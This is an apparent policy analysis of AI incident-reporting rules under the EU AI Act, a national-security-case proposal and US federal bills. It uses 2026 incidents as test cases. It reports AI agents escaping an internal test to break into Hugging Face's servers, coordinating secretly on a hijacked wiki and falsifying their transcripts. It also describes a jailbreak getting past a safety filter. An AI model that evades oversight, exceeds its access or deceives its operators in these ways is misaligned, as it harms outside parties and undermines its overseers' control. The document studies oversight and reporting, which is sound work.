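Signatories also agree to look for incidents by monitoring news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other outsiders a way to report problems. The Code's preamble says record-keeping has to start early because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of a serious incident. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This falls well short of a safe harbour, because the AI Office does not promise not to use the report against the provider.

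Providers that have not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may demonstrate compliance by other suitable methods. They can use the reporting form that the Commission published in November 2025, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes as following the Code's ninth commitment. However, they have no fixed deadline, so if they report after three weeks, the AI Office has to argue that the delay was undue. They can also argue that a cybersecurity breach is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms in the Act. This argument might succeed, because the Code is voluntary and can't enlarge the legal definition.

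### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. By contrast, Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

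The Act's text gives Küsters a good deal of support. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and one of the two models was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

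The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, so testing it was not testing "prior to" its release. This is probably the best argument for a duty to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. But the Act covers harm that a system indirectly leads to, so Sol did not have to be the main cause.

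The agents copied private data and code, but it is debatable whether this was "serious harm to property". If they copied personal data, the incident might have involved a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The question of harm is much easier to settle for a signatory of the Code such as OpenAI, because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches.

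The case for reporting therefore depends partly on luck. If all of the agents had run on the prototype and OpenAI had never signed the Code, Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion, but OpenAI would have had a strong argument that it had no duty to report it to the AI Office. A future incident is quite likely to involve only a prototype, because companies usually test their most capable models before releasing them. On these facts, Bastians and Herbosch seem right about both the intrusion and the gap.

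The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from "the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). On that reading, a model still in testing three months before it goes on sale is already covered. It is harder to apply the Act to a prototype that never goes on sale, unless the prototype came from the same pre-training run as a released model and the AI Office treats the two as versions of one model. If coverage depends on release, nobody may know whether an incident was reportable until months after the reporting deadline.

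Article 2(8) has its own exception, for "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses the phrase for a planned, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so the exception does not cover an agent that escapes and reaches another company's servers.

A company might use an unreleased model internally for months to write software or run experiments, and an agent could cause an incident during that work. According to one of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret the law but do not bind them, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that the use does not affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for a company's main product may fail the first condition, and one that copies strangers' personal data probably fails the second.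 The AI Office could therefore have stronger grounds to require a report of an incident during ordinary internal work than of one during a test, even if both caused the same harm to someone outside the company.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He attributes this to the Act's origins as product legislation, which focuses on when a company puts a product on the market.

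### What OpenAI reported

Reuters journalist Yun Chee Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. The Act keeps what companies send confidential, so the public learns very little about the intrusion from the notification.

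The record on other incidents is worse. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to each other there over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving an incident report but would not give its date. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct without seeing the report or its date.

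A spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had not sent a formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information.

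Soares says the Act required the missing RubyGems report. This may be too strong. If OpenAI's version is correct, it is hard to name a harm that would make the event a serious incident, and Euractiv acknowledges that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The same difficulty applies to the wiki. Two months of secret coordination among agents is alarming, but the definition depends only on harm, and nobody has demonstrated a theft or measurable harm there.

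### What the AI Office can do

A report can lead to an investigation, but it does not oblige the AI Office to act. Officials can demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). They can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said in The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers.

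The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a limit of $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about security and copyright. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. A good set of incident reports would already have contained these facts.

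Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would be a different violation from failing to report, and it might suit the Commission better because the Commission would not have to prove that each event caused one of the four harms. The Commission would still have to deal with the research exemption.

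### Who investigates, and who learns

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, criticises the EU rules for not requiring independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Under Article 73 the provider investigates its own system, and under the Code it writes its own root cause analysis. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or demand more evidence, but it doesn't have to. A developer with a similar test environment has no right to see what went wrong in another developer's environment.

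The Commission has not answered this criticism directly. In September, reporters asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. A spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. The Office can therefore press a company to fix its own faults, but this does not warn other companies about them.

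Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. The experts behind the Code had already suggested expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people in 2025. A larger staff could compare root cause analyses from several companies and publish the common faults without naming anyone. It still wouldn't solve the problem of detecting incidents, since outside researchers discovered both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. The Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, which gives it at least one source of information besides the companies.

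### The five test events in the EU

The table assumes that each event takes place in the EU and that the developers in events B, C and D provide models with systemic risk.

| Event | Reportable in December 2026? | After the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned model harms a patient | Not under the AI Act | The injury still falls under medical-device law |
| B: stolen model weights | Yes, within five days, if the developer has signed the Code; otherwise arguable | No change |
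| C: phishing of grid staff | Probably not | No change |
| D: agent enters another firm's servers | Probably, if the model is on the market and the developer has signed the Code; disputed if the model is unreleased | No change |
| E: hiring model rejects women | Only if the tool uses a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Yes, within 15 days |

The software in Event A reads scans for a hospital, so it will normally be a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The supplier would instead report the injury under the EU's medical-device rules, which long predate the AI Act. Those rules may well produce a report, but its readers will be looking for a faulty device and might not think to ask about poisoned training data.

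In Event B, a developer that has signed the Code would have to report the theft of the weights within five days, even if nobody has used them. A developer that has not signed could argue that it has no duty to report, because no AI system malfunctioned and the only loss so far is its own.

In event C, the grid never went down, so there was no disruption to report. If an employee had revealed a password and the criminal had used it to enter the grid's network, the developer might have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but only after learning that its model had written the messages.

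The EU differs most from California on Event E, because California's law does not cover discrimination. Sex discrimination in hiring breaches EU law that protects a fundamental right, so the tool's provider will have to report it once the postponed rules apply. If the tool has harmed applicants in several countries, the deadline may be two days. Until those rules apply, a report is due only if the underlying model came from a provider covered by Article 55 and that provider has reason to think the model contributed to the discrimination. The model's provider is unlikely to see the employer's decisions, and Article 55 does not require the employer to disclose them.

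## A proposed incident regime for national-security threats

The EU AI Act and the US state laws mostly define a reportable event by its results, such as a death. In 2025 Ortega proposed a different test for US federal law. The developer of a frontier model would first explain in writing why the model does not threaten national security. The developer would then have to report anything that cast doubt on that explanation, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

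### The national security case

Ortega calls the written explanation a national security case. He adapted it from the safety case, which engineers write in several dangerous industries. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before licensing a company to build or operate a facility, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI*.

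A safety case has a scope, which specifies the system and the uses it covers, and an objective, which states how safe the system must be. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly chance of less than one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. An argument then breaks the objective into smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

In a national security case, the top claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. A supporting claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit weaknesses in real systems. The evidence could be an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it.

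Ortega defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help a non-expert secretly intercept the signals between machines at a power facility. If the developer then finds the model coaching someone through that attack on an electricity substation, the claim looks false, and the developer must report the event even if the substation is unharmed. Most events involving the model wouldn't weaken any claim, so the developer wouldn't need to report them.

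Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Ortega worked, worded the definition differently in its summary, *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), which describes an incident as a situation that "invalidates" the case by weakening a claim. That is a higher bar, because one odd test result can weaken a claim without invalidating the whole case.

### Why a response team might prefer it

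Ortega compares his definition with the OECD's definition of hazards as events that "could plausibly lead to" harm. He accepts that the OECD wording covers near misses and every threat to national security, but objects that it leaves too much for people to work out during an emergency.

In his example, a developer learns that someone is about to use its model to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. Whether this could plausibly threaten national security depends on how the plant works, and the staff on call may know nothing about water systems. Experts can do this harder analysis before release, when they have time. If the safety case already claims that the model can't strengthen such attacks, the staff only have to compare the event with that claim.

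Apollo Research makes a similar point about ordinary cybersecurity teams. They miss attacks if their definition of an incident is too narrow and waste time if it is too broad, and a complicated definition gives attackers longer to do damage.

### From a phishing attack to new rules

The proposal has three phases, which Ortega illustrates with a phishing attack on an electricity grid, much like event C.

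During preparation, the developer writes its case, admitting that the model could help with a cyberattack but claiming that its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. After release, the developer discovers that someone has used the model to develop a sophisticated phishing attack on grid employees, presumably to bring down the grid. Staff study the requests, consult the case and conclude that the event weakens the claim about jailbreaks.

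In the second phase, rapid response, the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. In the example, it calls an emergency line after six hours, describes the attack, says that it has blocked the attacker's internet addresses and passes on what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid's operators, checks that the attack has not begun, helps protect the employees and gives the addresses to law enforcement. If a model had helped someone make a biological weapon, the agency would instead coordinate other departments to speed up vaccine production or order social distancing.

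Ortega wants named contacts on both sides and a phone line or inbox that someone watches day and night. This modest requirement would have helped in September 2026, when almost 36 hours passed before an Australian official read OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

The third phase, which Ortega calls hardening defences, begins 20 days later. The agency decides to investigate because the attack undermined a central claim. It obtains access to the model and the full record of the attacker's requests and the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Investigators find that a new jailbreak got past Llama Guard, a small model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. They then vary the attacker's prompts and measure how the main model's scores for possible next words change, which shows which parts of the prompt made the jailbreak work.

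The agency issues two orders. Developers whose cases don't cover phishing must add it, and all developers must test new models against a set of jailbreaks the agency built from this incident. Both orders apply to companies that had nothing to do with the attack, and the EU rules have no equivalent.

In Ortega's example, the new rules prevent similar attacks, which is too optimistic. Tests built from one filter's failures will mostly help developers whose filters fail in the same way, and attackers will look for jailbreaks outside the test set. The investigation also identifies only the prompt that got past the filter, not why the developer trusted the filter or why its own testers had never tried phishing.

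### The precedents

Ortega justifies each part of the scheme by citing US rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. He calls these fields and frontier AI "security-critical" because the worst event in each could kill thousands of people within months. Aviation fits this description least well because its deadliest accident, the 1977 collision of two airliners in Tenerife, killed 583 people. Ortega reaches a death toll in the thousands only by counting the attacks of 11 September 2001.

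| Part of the proposal | Nuclear power | Aviation | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting events without harm | An emergency cooling system switches on | A fire in flight, or a crew member too ill to work | An organism escapes containment, for instance in a spill |
| Fast notice | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | Immediately | 24 hours |
| Containment | Partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island meltdown | Closure of US airspace within an hour of the first impact on 11 September | Quarantine in Singapore during the 2003 SARS outbreak |
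| Investigation | Staff interviews and operating logs | Visits to the crash site, flight and maintenance records | Laboratory inspections without warning |
| New rules | Fire-safety rules in 1980, after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 | Reinforced cockpit doors after 11 September | No example given |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows. The containment examples fit less closely. The governor of Pennsylvania, not the nuclear regulator, announced the evacuation at Three Mile Island, and SARS was neither a laboratory accident nor an American case, as Ortega partly acknowledges.

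Ortega's best example of a near miss comes from the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. At noon on 21 August 2024, during maintenance, staff found that one reactor's secondary containment was not working. This barrier helps keep radioactive material in if the core melts. There was no meltdown or release, and the reactor kept running at full power. The operator still had to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours, and did so after seven and a half, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2024* (2024). Ortega writes that the barrier was out of action for eight hours, but in the notification "eight-hour" refers to the type of report.

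An AI equivalent would be a developer reporting that its jailbreak filter had stopped working, before anyone had exploited the failure. Neither California's law nor the EU's would require that report.

Companies can easily misapply even a clear rule, as happened at the same reactor seven weeks later. A faulty hatch latch put the barrier out of action again, and staff had it working within about three hours. The operator decided that it didn't have to report immediately, then found on further review that it did, and notified the regulator more than a month late, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 10, 2024* (2024). If a company can misjudge a broken latch on a system it had reported correctly that summer, AI developers will surely misjudge some jailbreaks.

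Nuclear operators can report an event and withdraw the report later. In September 2025 the operator of another Millstone reactor reported degraded sealant in a building and withdrew the report two days later (NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 09, 2025* (2025)). The same option would make Ortega's 24-hour deadline easier to meet, because a developer could report an event before it was sure that the event was reportable.

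Reports of harmless events can also show a regulator that a safeguard is failing repeatedly. Dominion Energy's *Licensee Event Report 2020-005-00* (2020) documents a loss of secondary containment at the same reactor in October 2020. Because the operator had to report each failure, the regulator could see that the barrier had failed at least three times in about four years. If the rule had required reports only after a release of radiation, none of these failures would have been reported.

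### What carries over to AI

Ortega is one of many researchers who look to nuclear power for lessons. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of the analogy argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the analogy can still supply concepts, show what won't work for AI and get people to take ambitious proposals seriously.

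This defence doesn't help Ortega much, because he wants to copy the rules themselves, and Hatz accepts that direct copying would require close similarity. Ortega establishes a similarity only in the number of possible deaths. That is a good reason to put a heavy duty on AI developers, but it doesn't show that a nuclear operator's methods for finding and reporting faults would work for them.

Like licensed nuclear sites, frontier AI developers are few enough for an agency to station inspectors at all of them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, according to Buhl and colleagues, and the NRC keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. Those inspectors are present where a reactor's failures begin, but a model's failures can first appear on the computers of a grid company or a hospital that the developer has never dealt with.

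A larger difference is that engineers know a lot about how reactors fail. The NRC can name the systems that keep a core cool and require a report whenever one of them switches on. Nobody can write such a list for a frontier model, and in Ortega's example the developer had not thought of phishing. Letting each developer write its own list and correct it after every surprise is a sensible way to handle this ignorance, but it departs from the precedent, because the NRC writes the criteria and reactor operators only apply them.

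A reporting deadline that starts at discovery works much better for mechanical faults, such as a broken latch, than for AI security incidents, which people or AI agents may try to hide. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 disguised their purpose, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified their transcripts.

The precedents are also slow. The fire-safety rules came five years after the Browns Ferry fire, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that time. The agency in Ortega's example starts its investigation within three weeks, but he sets no deadline for finishing it or for issuing new rules.

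Finally, Ortega's proposal would give one agency powers that aviation splits between two. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't make rules, which is the aviation regulator's job. Wei and Heim think this is one reason companies cooperate with the board. Ortega's agency would receive the reports, investigate them and impose the changes. The NRC already does all three, so there is a precedent, but companies have more reason to be guarded with an investigator that can also impose changes on them.

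Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting across nine US industries generally covers severe harm, while systems for reporting near misses tend to be voluntary. They also found a consensus that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. Ortega would make near-miss reporting mandatory without offering that protection.

### How a developer could avoid reports

A developer that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. Ortega concedes this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some general claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If criminals then used the model to write malicious software, that would count as an incident even if the case never mentioned it.

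This solution gives up much of the proposal's main advantage. Staff on call can quickly see whether the model has coached someone through an attack that the case names. But to decide whether an event weakens the claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk", they have to judge how dangerous the event is, which is very close to asking whether it could plausibly lead to serious harm. A case would need specific claims to settle common events quickly and general claims to cover unexpected ones. For a response team, this would still improve on the OECD wording, but by less than Ortega suggests.

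Two developers could also have different reporting duties after the same event. Suppose a user gets past a model's safeguards and asks for help with an attack, but the model's advice is useless. A developer that had claimed its safeguards withstand jailbreaks would have to report this, while one that had only claimed its model is bad at hacking would not, because the event supports that claim. A count of incidents by company would then partly reflect how each company had chosen to argue that its model was safe.

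### When is a claim weaker?

Ortega sets no standard of evidence for deciding when an event weakens a claim, and leaves that question to further research. Read literally, "weakens" covers anything that makes a claim slightly less likely to be true, so every successful jailbreak would count as an incident.

Companies tend to read vague rules in their own favour. Wei and Heim give the example of the US road-safety regulator, which was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that there were defects, gave misleading answers or said the problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

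UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, suggests a more exact approach. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard requires manufacturers to keep checking a safety case against data from actual use. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, describe these checks as measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false. For example, a safety case might claim that a certain kind of incident happens no more than once per 100 million kilometres across the whole fleet. A single incident would not disprove that claim, but a higher rate would.

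Suppose an AI developer claims that its safeguards stop at least 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. In one month it records 20,000 attempts, of which 150 succeed. The failure rate is 0.75%, so the claim holds and the developer has nothing to report. If 260 had succeeded, the rate would be 1.3% and it would have to call the agency.

This is clear, but it has two serious drawbacks. One of the 150 successes might be an attack on the electricity grid, which Ortega wants the agency to hear about. A developer that overlooks most successful attempts will also calculate a low failure rate, so poor monitoring would protect it from reporting. Rates probably suit minor misuse, with a separate rule that even a single attack on critical infrastructure must be reported.

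### What the proposal leaves out

Ortega acknowledges that his scheme covers only models that a company has released to the public, although he notes that developers could also write cases for internal use. He doesn't decide whether or how the scheme should apply to open-weight models. He mentions the option of making whoever hosts such a model responsible for reporting, which might work for a cloud company but not for a criminal with a private copy.

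Ortega also leaves open how hard developers should look for incidents. A developer could therefore comply fully with an excellent case that it never checks against what users do. Automated monitoring would not be enough by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Ortega does suggest that customers and companies building on a model may need their own way to report.

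It is also unclear whether any agency could do the work. Investigators would have to reproduce jailbreaks, examine a model's internal workings and tell a sound safety argument from one that is only plausible. Buhl and colleagues warn that reviewing a safety case takes subjective judgement, so inadequate cases may sometimes pass. They also warn that an agency may come to depend on the industry for its expertise.

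The closest US equivalent to such an agency is a testing centre in the Department of Commerce. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that five major developers had agreed to let the centre test their models before release, and that it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also allow it to assess models after release, according to NIST. This experience would be useful for the third phase, though testing a model differs from reviewing a company's argument that the model is safe.

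In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the agency's standards for national security cases were also secret, outsiders could not tell whether it was approving weak standards.

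### Premises from 2025

Ortega wrote in March 2025 that publicly available AI systems did not appear to pose much danger. He expected this to change within a few years, partly because OpenAI had raised its rating of its systems' cyber and weapons risks from "low" to "medium" within months. The change came sooner, with the Claude Code campaign of September 2025 and then the Hugging Face intrusion.

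Some of his sample claims are now dated as a result, because they concern whether a model can help an unskilled person carry out an attack. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work itself, so a case now also has to cover what a model can do with very little human help.

The burden on developers has also changed. Ortega expected it to be small while models were harmless, because a developer could argue that its model was incapable of serious harm, and few events would weaken that claim. It is now hard to argue that the best models are incapable of helping with a cyberattack, so developers have to argue that their safeguards work. Every successful bypass can weaken that claim. A scheme that would have produced a few reports in early 2025 might produce many today.

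### Events B, C and D

| Event | As proposed | If extended to internal use |
|---|---|---|
| B: stolen model weights | Reportable if the model is public and its case relies on safeguards | Also reportable if the model is unreleased |
| C: phishing of grid staff | Reportable once the developer discovers it | No change |
| D: agent enters another firm's servers | Arguable if the model is public; otherwise no | Reportable |

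Whether a developer must report event B, the theft of a frontier model, depends on its safety case. If the case relies on filters and monitoring, the theft undermines it immediately, since the thief can run the model without them. If the case shows that the model is too weak to be dangerous in anyone's hands, the theft changes little, unless the thief can train the model further. This is sensible because the duty to report depends on the danger the theft creates. The duty would also cover an intruder who had access to the weights for a week and may have copied them.

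The proposal does best on Event C, the phishing of grid staff. This event falls outside California's law and probably the EU's, but under Ortega's scheme the misuse is enough to count as an incident if the case includes a claim about cyberattacks or jailbreaks.

In event D, an agent escapes from an internal test. If the agent runs on an unreleased model, the developer has not written a safety case, so there is no claim to weaken. If the model is already public, its safety case presumably claims that it stays under human control, and the escape is evidence against that. The developer could reply that it had switched off safeguards for the test, so the escape proves little about the public version.

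Extending the scheme to internal use would remove this argument. A developer would have to write a case before its staff ran the agents, and the case would almost certainly claim that agents can't leave the test environment, which Event D would disprove.

The extension would have made the biggest difference at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company would have had until 6 July, the day before testing resumed, to report that the agents had taken over an internal service. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen two days later. Ortega doesn't explicitly give the agency the power to halt a test, but the agency could have raised concerns before the agents started again.

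Extending the scheme would also mean many more calls, since agents may have escaped from hundreds or thousands of tests that summer. Graded deadlines like the NRC's are one way to handle the volume. A developer could telephone within hours about a seized server but take longer to report an escape that did no harm.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has made a narrower proposal, which would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models but would not require incident reports (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). An agency with this information would know where to expect internal incidents, but it would still depend on the company to report them.

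A case for internal use might also have helped OpenAI's own staff. Those who let testing continue after the alert of 27 June had to decide during the event how much an agent's strange behaviour mattered. Ortega wrote his definition for this situation. If they had had a written claim about what the agents could not do, they could have checked the alert against it two weeks before the break-in.

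## The dispute over a US federal duty to report

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires AI developers to report AI incidents to the government. Ortega's scheme would need a new law, and two bills in the House of Representatives would create simpler reporting duties. The White House has demanded reports without waiting for Congress.

### The proposals

The mildest proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is a voluntary national reporting hub, which Robusto describes in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could report both incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, and reporters could choose to give their names only to the hub's staff. ARI would put the hub at NIST, which doesn't regulate companies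 and already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants to make reporting compulsory. Under his bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The developer of such a model would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these things had happened:

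- The model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission.
- Someone gained access to the model's weights or had a credible chance of stealing them, or the model itself tried to send them out.
- The model turned out to be capable of seriously helping with cyberattacks or weapons such as biological ones, or of greatly speeding up AI research.
- One of these dangers nearly caused serious harm, and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

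If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. According to Moran's press release, as reproduced by Capitol Releases, the 48-hour rule also covers evidence that a model can improve itself, but the bill's 48-hour provision does not mention such evidence.

LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. Two California Democrats joined as cosponsors in August, and PolicyRisk's *HR9477* lists no votes on the bill.

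A month later, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the broader FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the bill came seven weeks after the draft of that proposal appeared and had four cosponsors from both parties.

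The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them: theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill would close the gap in California's 24-hour rule, which usually doesn't apply to an escaped agent until someone is hurt.

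Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He favoured a common federal standard for incident reporting, said the draft's risk threshold came directly from California law, and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. A reporting duty based on that threshold would miss most of the events of 2026, as California's did.

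Hoefer recounts that in October the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that AI developers report any incident with their models at once and promptly repair the damage. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, to design a reporting process. Only Congress can attach a fine to such a demand, and the guidance federal agencies published the next day was voluntary.

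| Proposal | Who reports | Deadline | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's hub | Anyone who wants to | None | No |
| Moran's bill | Developers of models that Commerce designates | 7 days, or less for an imminent or ongoing risk | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Any company that trains a frontier model | 72 hours | Only in the category for catastrophes |
| White House demand | AI developers | Immediately | Not specified |

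The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What the two bills would catch

Both bills do much better than the state laws on event B, the theft of a frontier model. Neither covers harm from ordinary AI systems.

| Event | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned model harms a patient | No, because a model that only reads scans is unlikely to qualify | No |
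| B: stolen model weights | Yes, within 7 days | Yes, within 72 hours |
| C: phishing of grid staff | Arguable | No |
| D: agent enters another firm's servers | Probably | Probably, as a loss of control |
| E: hiring model rejects women | No | No |

Whether Event C would have to be reported is arguable, because Moran's bill covers capabilities and near misses but never mentions misuse as such. The developer would have to report it if the phishing messages showed that its model could seriously endanger the grid. The developer could argue that they don't, because many people can write a convincing email without AI.

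The difference in deadlines would have mattered after OpenAI's near miss of 5 July. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, like New York's, would have passed before the agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face. Moran's seven-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in, unless Commerce had set a shorter one for ongoing risks.

### The case for compulsion

A developer bears only a small part of the harm that its model can do to national security. Suppose a company discovers that someone has copied its best model. Reporting the theft would cost the company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, but it would save the company $5 million and prevent $200 million in damage to everyone else. The company would lose $15 million by reporting, even though the total benefit would far exceed the cost.

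A large enough fine can change that calculation. Moran's bill allows up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so failing to report for 100 days could cost a company $200 million. If the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $20 million, and reporting is cheaper. The FRONTIER Act's limit of $1 million a day gives an expected fine of $10 million, which isn't quite enough in this example. California's limit of $1 million for a single violation gives an expected fine of $100,000.

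Voluntary disclosure is also selective. Anthropic gave technical traces of the 2025 Claude Code campaign only to organisations that had agreements with it. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent agent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake-detection company, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that when firms hide a breach, only the attackers know about it.

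Mandatory reporting could even help the more careful developers. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the whole industry for harm done by its least responsible company. A company that publishes its failures also looks worse than rivals that keep quiet, and requiring all of them to report would reduce that disadvantage.

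The best argument for a duty to report to the government, rather than better disclosure among companies, is that officials can combine reports. Suppose a hostile state uses one company's model to study an electricity substation, another's to write emails to the substation's staff and a third's to write malware. Each company sees only the activity on its own model and bans the account. An agency that received all three reports could recognise the target and warn the grid operator, and it might already have intelligence about the attackers. Moran's bill would let Commerce pass reports to intelligence and law enforcement agencies for this kind of work.

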